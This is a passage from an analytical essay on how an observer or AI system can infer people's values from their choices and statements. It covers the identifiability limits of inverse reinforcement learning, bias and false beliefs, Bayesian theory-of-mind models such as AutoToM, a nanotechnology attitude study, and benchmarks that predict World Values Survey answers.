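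Some values can't be identified from a person's choices, however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards are unidentifiable if the environment contains an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what people do. Suppose Miriam hates rainy winters. She can't affect the rain, so she makes the same choices as she would if she loved it. People care about many things they can't affect, such as whether a distant species survives. To learn these values, the observer has to rely on what people say or infer them from their other values.

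### Ends and beliefs together

Choices depend on beliefs as well as ends, and the observer may know neither. If Miriam values the vaccine only as protection against the flu, its value is her stake in avoiding the flu times how much she expects the vaccine to reduce her risk. A value of +8 could come from a stake of 100 and a reduction of 8 percentage points, a stake of 200 and a reduction of 4, or a stake of 20 and a reduction of 40. Her decision about the vaccine fits all three equally well.

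To separate a person's ends from her beliefs, the observer needs a value that depends on only one of them. For instance, what Miriam would give up to be rid of a flu she already has shows how much she minds having the flu, whatever she believes about the vaccine. Asking her how well she thinks the vaccine works would reveal her belief more directly, if she answers accurately.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show what happens when an observer overlooks such a belief. They imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows the way concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

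They turned this into mazes with two goals. Some of the blocks had gaps that a traveller could walk through but might mistake for solid wall. In one scenario, a simulated traveller preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps. Only one of the three mazes let her reach pink without using a gap, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, because she had gone there more often. A second algorithm, which considered each combination of preferences and beliefs, correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because all three journeys made sense if she preferred pink and didn't know about the gaps.

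A hundred people watched the same journeys and judged which goal the traveller preferred and whether she knew about the gaps. Their answers were much closer to the second algorithm's. This supports de Font-Reaulx's view that people infer values and beliefs together. But the mazes involved only two goals and one belief that could be wrong, and the second algorithm started with the right alternatives, whereas someone observing Miriam first has to think of the possible ends and mistakes.

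Beliefs can remain uncertain even after extensive observation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an AI's behaviour can reveal its world model, and treats that model as only partly identifiable. It considers what the AI might do in changed conditions under any model that fits its behaviour, without trying to list every such model. Similarly, if every plausible combination of Miriam's ends and beliefs implies that she will refuse a useless vaccine, an observer can predict her refusal without knowing which combination is correct.

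People's beliefs and skills also change while an observer watches them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer rewards from someone still learning to act well. In one version of the problem, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, the learner gradually settles into a pattern where better actions are more likely. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues prove that some inference methods are guaranteed to work in these settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Someone's early attempts at a new diet, for example, may reveal more about their knowledge of food than about what they want.

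### When nobody knows how rational the person is

So far the observer has assumed that people pursue their ends fairly sensibly, apart from ignorance and occasional mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and tries to work out both parts from this.

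Behaviour alone then places no restriction on the rewards. A planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards were, so any reward function the observer proposes can be made to fit. An AI that tried to serve this person would also have no safe policy. Whatever policy it followed, there would be some reward function on which it fell short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

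One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the rewards, and find that several absurd explanations do very well:

- Miriam values nothing and would behave as she does whatever she valued.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she is about to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
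- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she is about to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can construct each of these from a description of Miriam's behaviour. Any explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much simpler than these. A credible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large each was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. An accurate model would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

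If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and chooses sensible means, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to catch the flu and consistently chooses the means least likely to achieve it. The two explanations are about equally simple, since a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

The proof about absurd explanations holds only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that credible explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. But the sign reversal alone shows that simplicity isn't enough to identify a person's values.

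They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so people presumably share such assumptions already. The calculation about Miriam's vaccine used one too. The observer gave a probability of 0.8 that someone who wants to protect her father would want to wear a mask near him. If she systematically did the opposite of what served her ends, the mask would be evidence that she wanted to infect him.

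Hardly anyone would take that possibility seriously, and de Font-Reaulx can assume that people tend to want what they think will promote their ends. In practice, though, a roughly correct assumption may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate, for example, while psychologists find that people give extra weight to the immediate present. An algorithm that ignores this may infer that a person who keeps postponing a flu vaccination doesn't care about the flu. Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever model human behaviour perfectly, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they work out which errors each common model can tolerate.

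Some methods of inferring rewards from behaviour can fail when their model of that behaviour is slightly wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result on algorithms that assume people usually choose well and make serious mistakes less often. These algorithms reliably find the right policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Another result shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the estimated rewards. These are worst cases, and better models of behaviour reduced the errors in other experiments.

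Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a model on pairs of behaviour and known rewards, without telling it how the rewards lead to the behaviour, then having it estimate the rewards behind new behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, the model inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method requires that the new behaviour come from the same kind of source as the examples, and that someone know the rewards in those examples. An experimenter can tell a volunteer to move a block to a certain place, but can't assign someone a wish to protect their father. For most human ends, the examples would have to come from people's own accounts of what they want, and those accounts could be wrong.

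### Whether means follow ends in people

Experiments can test whether people's wants change when their ends do. Psychologists test this in animals by outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for something, make that thing less attractive, and see whether the animal still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whether or not they pressed. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. Later, when the lever no longer produced food, rats pressed less if their illness had followed the food they used to earn. Since they got no food during this test, they couldn't have learned from new experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new distaste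 for the food, much as Miriam would lose interest in the vaccine if she stopped minding the flu.

Training can weaken this link. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Volunteers pressed buttons for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. However, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in 2018 in which longer training did not have this effect on people. Repetition therefore seems to affect people less reliably than the animal experiments suggest.

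Even a clear habit wouldn't show that people still value a means once they no longer want its end. A volunteer may keep pressing a button for a snack they no longer want, and would say so if asked. In that case they have stopped valuing the pressing as well as the snack, and continue only out of habit. An observer who relies on behaviour would infer a value that the person doesn't have.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that something people first pursue as a means can become an end in itself. A former sailor who went to sea to earn a living may long for it when he no longer needs the money, and a miser keeps accumulating wealth he will never use. These cases are everyday observations, and other explanations are possible. The sailor may miss the company or the independence, which would make the sea a means to different ends.

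If Allport is right, an observer must also consider that the person may now want the thing for its own sake. Knowing why the sailor first went to sea then wouldn't reveal why he wants to go now, or whether another job with the same pay would satisfy him. To find out, the observer could offer him on land each thing the sea used to provide and see whether he still wants to sail.

A person can also want an end without wanting a means to it. They may want to be fit, believe that running would make them fit, and still not want to run. De Font-Reaulx's formula can account for this if they dislike running enough, or know an easier way to get fit. But they may also fail to connect running with their desire to be fit, or care about fitness only when they are thinking about it. Even someone who wants to run may not do it. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in a 2006 meta-analysis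 and found that interventions that changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. So an observer who never sees someone run can't conclude that the person doesn't want to run, let alone that they don't want to be fit.

### Asking why

Market researchers use an interview method called laddering, which resembles the questioning of Hume's man about his exercise. The interviewer asks what someone prefers about a product, then why that matters to them, and keeps asking why until they have no further reason. Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman's 1988 guide to the method gives the example of a woman who preferred strongly flavoured crisps because she ate fewer of them. Eating fewer kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure, and her figure supported her self-esteem.

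A ladder records what choices leave out, which is which value is a means to which and the person's belief that one leads to the other. With it, the observer could predict that this person would also like other things that help her eat less, and would lose interest in the strong flavour if it made her eat more.

But people may not know their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs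 before asking for the explanation. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

Both experiments involved low-stakes choices between options that were identical or that people had seen only briefly. They show that a fluent answer doesn't prove that the stated reason is the real one. Miriam may have thought about the vaccine for days, though, so they don't show that she is wrong when she says she wants it because of her father. Laddering adds another risk, because an interviewer who keeps asking why pressures people to produce a reason even when they have none.

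An observer can treat Miriam's answer as fallible evidence. Suppose she would name her father with a probability of 0.8 if he were her main reason, and 0.3 if he weren't, since naming him sounds better than saying she wants to keep her job. If the observer knows only that she wants the vaccine, her answer raises the probability that he is her main reason from 0.30 to 0.54. This helps less than learning about the mask did. Asking her whether she would still want the vaccine if her father moved abroad might help more, because the observer could later compare her answer with what she does.

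### Values that depend on false beliefs

Suppose an observer has correctly worked out a person's ends and beliefs, and one of the beliefs is false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, and who wouldn't smoke otherwise. He asks whether an AI should help this person to smoke, and leaves the question open.

The same formula gives different results depending on whether it uses his probabilities or the true ones. Suppose he values the pleasure of smoking at +5 and serious illness at −100, and thinks that smoking raises his chance of serious illness by 1 percentage point. Then smoking is worth 5 − 1 = +4 to him. If it really raises the chance by 30 points, its value with corrected beliefs is 5 − 30 = −25.

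The first number is his actual value, and the one an observer needs to predict whether he will accept a cigarette. An observer who saw him smoke and wrongly assumed he knew the risk would conclude that serious illness was no worse than about −17 to him, since anything worse would outweigh the pleasure. An AI with that estimate might neglect his health in decisions unrelated to smoking.

What the AI should do for the smoker is a separate question. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom de Font-Reaulx cites, describes a relevant case in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton asks what Lonnie would want his actual self to want if he had full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He would want himself to want clear fluids, so these are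 in his interest, whatever he wants now. On this view, an AI that cares about the smoker's good should go by the −25.

Railton's test differs from replacing one probability in the formula. The informed adviser knows everything about the actual person's situation, including any addiction, and might recommend cutting down gradually instead of stopping at once. Full knowledge might also change what the adviser wants for its own sake, in which case his ends would no longer be the ones the observer inferred.

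People may reasonably object to an AI that acts on what they would want if they knew more, because they have a claim to run their lives by their own judgement, even when it is mistaken. An AI that hides a smoker's cigarettes disregards that claim. It may also be wrong about the facts, or about what he would want if he knew them. The more of his beliefs it replaces with its own when inferring his wishes, the less the inference depends on what he has expressed.

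In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, it is right to pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide. There is usually time to warn a smoker, so an AI could tell him the risk instead of handing him cigarettes or hiding them. His response would also test the inference. If he understands and believes the warning but still wants to smoke, −25 was probably the wrong number, because he enjoys smoking more, or minds illness less, than the observer thought.

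## Whether the links can be generated for outcomes nobody has met

An observer who knows a person's ends still has to link them to outcomes. The person's choices and statements reveal many of these links for familiar outcomes. Nobody has yet made a choice about an outcome that is new to the world, so a model of the person has to generate the links itself.

### What a model has to supply

Suppose a company is about to start selling a pill that lets people live on two hours' sleep a night. Farid drives a delivery van and has two small children. To predict whether he would welcome the pill, a model has to work out which of his ends it would affect and how, how likely he thinks each effect is, and how he would trade those ends off against each other.

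Say the pill affects only two of his ends, having enough time with his children (a stake of 60) and staying healthy (a stake of 100). He thinks it would raise his chance of having enough time by 30 percentage points and lower his chance of staying healthy by 10. By the repaired means-end formula, the pill is worth

60 × 0.30 − 100 × 0.10 = +8

to him. His colleague Nadia, also a parent, has the same stakes and the same belief about health. But she expects the company to respond to the pill with longer shifts, so she thinks it would raise her chance of having enough time by only 5 points. For her it is worth 3 − 10 = −7. If Farid's stake in his health were 200 instead of 100, he would be against the pill too, at −2.

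Each of these requirements is hard to meet. There is no advance list of what is relevant to a new outcome. The pill might also affect the noise in Farid's street at night, his electricity bill, and whether his mother still feels lonely in the small hours. A complete list of his ends would help only if the model could also identify how the pill could affect them.

The number of possible routes grows rapidly with the number of outcomes. A Bayesian network has 25 possible arrangements of arrows for three outcomes, 29,281 for five, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Nearly all of them are absurd as accounts of what Farid believes, so a model needs a way to find the sensible ones without checking all the rest.

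Farid has never thought about the pill, so his world model contains no probabilities for its effects. He would have to work them out from more general beliefs, such as Nadia's belief that employers fill any hour their workers have free. Baker and colleagues (2009) sketch this arrangement, in which general knowledge of the world produces new beliefs in each situation, but they leave it out of the model they tested.

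The trade-offs may also be unfamiliar, since Farid has never had to weigh his health against several extra hours a day with his children. And he may care about the pill apart from its effects, for example if he finds a life almost without sleep repulsive in itself. In the formula, this is part of r(o), the outcome's intrinsic value, which nobody can derive from the outcome's effects.

### Possibilities written by hand

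Early work on Bayesian theory of mind avoided most of these difficulties because researchers wrote the possibilities down beforehand. In the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid and were told it was an alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Whenever the animation paused, people rated how likely each destination was. If the alien walked round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to B, they rated B less likely.

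Like the food-truck model, this one uses Bayes' rule to reason from actions, but it infers only the goal. The alien incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected value), so a higher β means fewer mistaken detours. Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the prior, each allowing a different kind of goal, and a simple rule based only on the alien's latest movement.

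In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a complete path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlations between each version's predictions and people's answers.

| Kind of goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
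|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A destination that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A destination with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment is the closest to predicting values for new outcomes, because people had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. When an alien had made a detour through the same square from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. Only the version of the model that allowed for a stop on the way predicted this well, and that version did badly on the second task. Good predictions therefore depended on the researchers having included the right kind of goal in the prior.

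They had also supplied the penalty for each step and the effect of each action. A stop could be at any square, but the model could not represent exercise as an alien's reason for moving. In the food-truck model, the designers also chose the set of possible beliefs. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), which compares methods for recognising what people intend, describes this dependence on hand-specified goals as a shared limitation of such approaches that restricts their use with open-ended instructions.

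### Proposing goals and then weighing them

People seem to infer someone's goal by thinking of a few plausible ones and then discarding those that don't fit. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this process and tests the model with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. Each round has nine to eleven blocks, which can spell about 150 to 800 English words. Exact Bayesian inference requires planning how to build every one of them, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of words.

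Their model uses a simple statistical model of letter sequences to propose words. If a player puts "i" on top of "nk", it might propose "pink". An inverse-planning model then calculates how probable the player's moves would be if that were the goal. Each new guess g gets the weight

P(g, plans, moves) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability of proposing g. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining an advantage merely because it comes to mind easily. After every move, the model adds new guesses, reweights the old ones and keeps a small sample. If the player now puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" loses most of its weight, since someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to do that.

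A hundred people played the game, typing in as many guesses as they liked at each pause. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how far the model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, and matched people most closely when it kept only two at a time. Exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two randomly chosen halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so the model missed part of what people had in common.

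Every goal in the game is a word in a dictionary, though the game feels open-ended. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using large language models to propose goals in wider settings.

### AutoToM step by step

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model at every stage, including the choice of variables. One of its example questions is whether Kavya, a florist, believes the roses in her shop are fresh. She sees them when they are fresh, a monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet.

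1. The language model extracts the question from the story, along with the facts, actions and remarks, in order of time.
2. It proposes the smallest Bayesian network that might answer the question. For Kavya, this contains the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes.
3. For each hidden variable, it suggests a few possible values. The system discards the implausible ones.
4. The language model estimates each probability in the network, such as how likely Kavya is to believe the roses are fresh given what she observes. The system combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
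5. The system scores the network by how certain the answer is, minus a penalty for each hidden variable.
6. If the score is too low, it tries adding another variable, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that improves the score most. If that doesn't help enough, it takes in an earlier moment of the story.

For Kavya, the first network gives a probability of 0.50, which favors neither answer. The entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty, is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With a complexity penalty of 0.04, the network scores −0.733. The system then adds her action and her goal, which provide evidence because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged.

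AutoToM correctly answered 80.9% of questions about people's mental states across five test collections. GPT-4o, the language model it uses, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. Networks that the researchers specified by hand raised the score only to 82.7%, so the system chose its variables almost as well as people did on these tests. Its advantage may be smaller over current language models, which have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues note that such tests typically use procedurally generated stories, in which a writer has already mentioned whatever matters.

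Real outcomes come without such help. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes suggests irrelevant possibilities and sometimes leaves out a variable that matters. The scoring rule may miss the second kind of error, because it rewards certainty rather than accuracy. A network that included Farid's children but left out his employer might give a confident answer about the pill, and nothing would then prompt the system to look further.

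### The systems of 2026

More recent systems divide the work between language models and Bayesian inference in different ways. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, study what people infer from everyday stories, such as one in which two people bite from the same burrito. A language model suggests what else the pair could have done, such as fetching a knife or going without. A second component scores every option for how well it satisfies their desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. The researchers wrote the rest of the model themselves. It includes a formula for discomfort,

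discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

in which γ determines how quickly closeness makes a risky act comfortable. If the pair are colleagues, biting the same burrito is strong evidence that they wanted it badly. If they are a couple, it is much weaker evidence, because sharing costs them little.

In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average judgements. Chen and colleagues also took the weights for desire, effort and discomfort that they had estimated from stories about food and applied them to stories about touch, sleeping arrangements and secrets. The correlation was 0.977, almost as high as with weights estimated from the new stories (0.988). People apparently assume similar trade-offs in different areas of life, which would help in predicting values for new outcomes. But observers attributed these trade-offs to characters in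 stories, and a real person's trade-offs may vary more from one area to another.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps someone build a structure without knowing their exact goal. For each candidate goal, a language model predicts what the person would do, then compares the predictions with what they did. This replaces the computationally intensive step of calculating the best plan for every goal, but the system still needs a set of candidate goals. *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes an earlier system, CLIPS, which applies the same idea to speech by using a language model to estimate how likely someone following a certain plan would be to give a certain instruction. *MindZero* (2026) goes further by training a language model to produce hypotheses about goals and beliefs, with probabilities, without an explicit Bayesian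 calculation.

All these systems start from what people do or say. None takes some of a person's values as input and returns another. AutoToM comes closest, because its networks can contain several mental states at once, and a researcher could enter a known want as evidence about an unknown one. Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

The parts for such a system exist. A language model could list the sleeping pill's possible effects and trace each one to one of Farid's ends, and his known values would indicate how much each effect matters to him. It would be harder to infer how likely he thinks each effect is. A language model can estimate what most people would expect from the pill, but Farid and Nadia disagree about it only because one of them expects it to lead to longer shifts. The system would have to find out how each of them expects employers to respond.

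### Catastrophes and new technologies

De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI that can reason from ends to means should easily infer people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes. People can tell that others would want to avoid such an event, even though nobody has expressed a view on it, because it would badly damage things they care about more fundamentally. He considers this good news for long-term AI safety. He argues for the claim but reports no test of it.

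The argument is strong for outcomes that damage every end they touch. Every term in the means-end formula is then negative, so the total is negative whatever the size of the stakes, and the observer doesn't need to know how the person trades off their ends. But a new technology usually helps some ends and harms others, so the sign of the total depends on those trade-offs.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an outcome affects ten of Farid's ends, and each effect is worth either +10 or −10 to him. An observer estimates the value of each effect with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of √10 × 10 ≈ 32. If a catastrophe harms all ten ends, its true value is −100, and the observer has less than one chance in a thousand of getting the sign wrong. If a technology helps six ends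 and harms four, its true value is +20, and an observer who knows Farid equally well has about a 26% chance of getting the sign wrong.

The errors may not be independent, though. Someone who thinks scientists always exaggerate will expect less harm to all ten ends at once, and someone who expects a disaster to bring about a better world may even welcome it. De Font-Reaulx describes only a normal human attitude, which excludes such people. But an observer could also predict normal attitudes by generalising from plagues and earthquakes, which people already hate. As with the scorpion, both methods give the same prediction, so a correct prediction wouldn't show that derivation was needed.

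Many decisions also depend on how much a person values an outcome, not just on whether the value is positive or negative. Suppose an AI considers a project worth +50 to Farid that carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000 to him, the risk lowers the project's expected value by 10, and the project is still worthwhile. If it is worth −10,000, the risk lowers the expected value by 100, and the project is not worthwhile. To choose correctly, the AI has to know how much he cares about the catastrophe, which depends on stakes and probabilities it could ignore when it only needed the sign.

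Calling an event a catastrophe already implies that it would harm what people care about. An AI comparing plans would instead have a description such as "this fertiliser kills a certain soil microbe". The difficult step is finding out that crops depend on the microbe, which takes knowledge of biology rather than of Farid. If he doesn't know about the microbe, the value of its loss calculated from his own probabilities is about zero, even though he would be horrified by the famine that followed.

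De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome by how they would judge it if they encountered it, but his formula uses the probabilities they have now. The definition and the formula can therefore disagree about new outcomes. They give nearly the same value for Miriam's vaccine, because she already has firm beliefs about it. They can differ more for an unfamiliar technology, because the person has yet to form most of the relevant beliefs.

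### What people made of nanotechnology

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices, shows how much can depend on those beliefs. Opinion polls in the 2000s found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but those who did were considerably more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers concluded that support would grow as people learned more. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this prediction in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

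Researchers surveyed about 1,850 Americans and measured their cultural values, meaning their outlook on matters such as equality, community and commerce. One group read balanced information about the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology, and the other did not. Both groups judged whether the risks or the benefits were greater. According to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% had heard little or nothing of nanotechnology before the study, yet 90% had an opinion from the outset. The brief describes these opinions as rapid emotional responses.

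Cultural values did little to predict the answers of people who had not read the balanced text. Reading it split opinion along cultural lines. People with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality and environmental damage, mostly saw greater risks, while people with more favourable attitudes to commerce saw greater benefits.

The means-end formula predicts the first half of this result. Someone may care deeply about pollution, but if they have no idea whether nanotechnology causes any, their concern gives them no reason to be for or against it. A person's known ends are evidence of how they value a new outcome only once they have beliefs that connect the two. An observer who assumed that egalitarians were wary of nanotechnology would have been right only after the egalitarians had read the text.

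The second half is harder to fit into the formula. Everyone in the informed group read the same text, but the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that people's predispositions guide how they interpret the information. If so, a person's values affect their probabilities as well as their stakes, and two readers with identical stakes can end up on opposite sides, as Farid and Nadia do over the pill.

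When a person's values shape their beliefs, an observer can use those values as evidence about the beliefs. For example, a person's outlook on commerce may help predict what they will conclude from a report they haven't read yet. A model that estimates the person's ends but assumes they have an average reader's beliefs will miss this connection, and therefore much of the disagreement between people.

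The experiment doesn't settle whether derivation or statistics is the better method. The split followed people's existing attitudes to technological risk in general. A population model with data on how egalitarians felt about earlier technologies could have predicted it without representing any causal path, despite de Font-Reaulx's objection that statistics need precedents. The experiment also compared groups, and a method that predicts a clear difference between groups can still be wrong about many individuals. And whether benefits outweigh risks is partly a question of fact, so the answers reflect beliefs as well as values.

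A population model could easily have gone wrong by relying on the early polls about nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology* (2008), Pew Charitable Trusts' summary of the findings, reports that people with pro-commerce values were more likely to know about nanotechnology. Kahan's explanation is that people who are enthusiastic about technology learn about new inventions before others do, so their enthusiasm led to their familiarity rather than the reverse. A model trained on the well-informed minority would therefore have predicted too much support from everyone else.

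An AI could avoid some of this guesswork by describing a new technology to a person and asking what they think, but their answer might depend on what the AI chooses to tell them. Someone who first hears of nanotechnology as a treatment for cancer may judge it differently from someone who first hears of a leak at a factory, so "how they would judge it if they encountered it" may not refer to a single value unless the encounter is specified.

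## How accurately known values predict unknown ones

Chajewska and Koller didn't test their model on hidden answers, but other researchers have since run such tests on surveys. They give a predictor some of a person's answers and count how many of the remaining answers it predicts correctly.

The number of correct predictions means little on its own, because if 90% of people say that family is important to them, someone who knows nothing about Ben has a 90% chance of being right about him. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore compares language models with predictors that use no language model. The simplest predicts the most common answer to the question for everyone. A stronger one uses the answers of people in the same demographic group, or in a broader group if necessary. The study fits these predictors to half of the respondents and scores them on the other half. Someone's known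 values help only if they lead to better predictions than these predictors make.

### Answers to the World Values Survey

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately a person's known values predict their other values. They used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust, migration and politics. They turned 253 of its questions into statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and recorded which ones each of about 93,000 people had chosen. For each of 800 people they set aside, they gave a predictor up to 200 of the person's statements and had it predict the person's answers to 39 other questions, three on each of 13 subjects. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

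Each question had a coarse version, usually with two options (such as agree or disagree), and a fine version, usually with three or four (such as agree strongly or agree somewhat).

| Predictor | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
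| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Vote of the 24 most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small language model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

With 200 statements about each person, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the coarse version than a baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The statements raised its score by almost nine points, but that didn't make up for its poor initial estimates of how common each answer was. On the fine version, it scored 13 points below that baseline, and it did better with demographics alone than with 200 statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other language models that Jiang and colleagues tested, scored 64.7% on the coarse version.

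The last two rows show that the known values contained useful information. To predict someone's answer, the vote takes the majority answer among the 24 people in the record who share the most statements with them. The trained model is a small version of Llama 3.1 trained on other people's answers, from up to 1,600 people for each question. Before this training it scored 54.3%. Out of 39 questions, the most common answer is right about 25 times and the trained model about 29 times. Knowing a great deal about a person therefore removes a little over a quarter of the errors made by always guessing the most common answer.

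Some of this gain might come from inferring where the person lives. The most common answer in the table is the most common one worldwide, so a predictor that could tell a German from an Egyptian would have an advantage even with no other information. To separate these effects, we can use another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who trained a model on both demographics and value statements, then tested it with one at a time. Given only demographics, which included country, age, education and religion, it scored 68.0% on the coarse version, three points above the worldwide majority. Given only value statements, it scored 73.7%, almost six points more than with demographics. People's values therefore seem to reveal something about their other values that their demographics don't.

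More statements help, but each adds less than the one before. The first 50 raised GPT-4o's score from 54.8% to 60.6%, and the next 150 added only three more points. This would happen if many of the statements repeat the same information, as in the earlier calculation with correlated values.

Accuracy also depends on whose answers the predictor learned from. When Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model on each continent, most did best or second best on people from their own continent. But the model trained on North Americans was the most accurate for South Americans, and a model trained on the whole world matched or beat the continental ones everywhere.

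### Which values predict which

GPT-4o predicted people's views on happiness and ethical norms relatively well. It did relatively badly on economic values and on the postmaterialist index, which has people choose between national goals like order and free speech. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o statements on one subject at a time and checked how well it predicted views on the others. Statements on a subject did not always work best for predicting answers on that same subject, and some worked surprisingly well for different subjects. This is some evidence against Miller's suspicion that one type of value reveals little about another. But all of the statements came from a survey of social attitudes, which leaves out most of the tastes in food, clothes and music that Miller had in mind.

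Most of the 200 statements a predictor was given were on different subjects from the question it had to answer, but some were on the same subject. It is fairly easy to predict whether someone believes in heaven if they have already said they believe in hell, so a harder test leaves out every statement on the question's subject.

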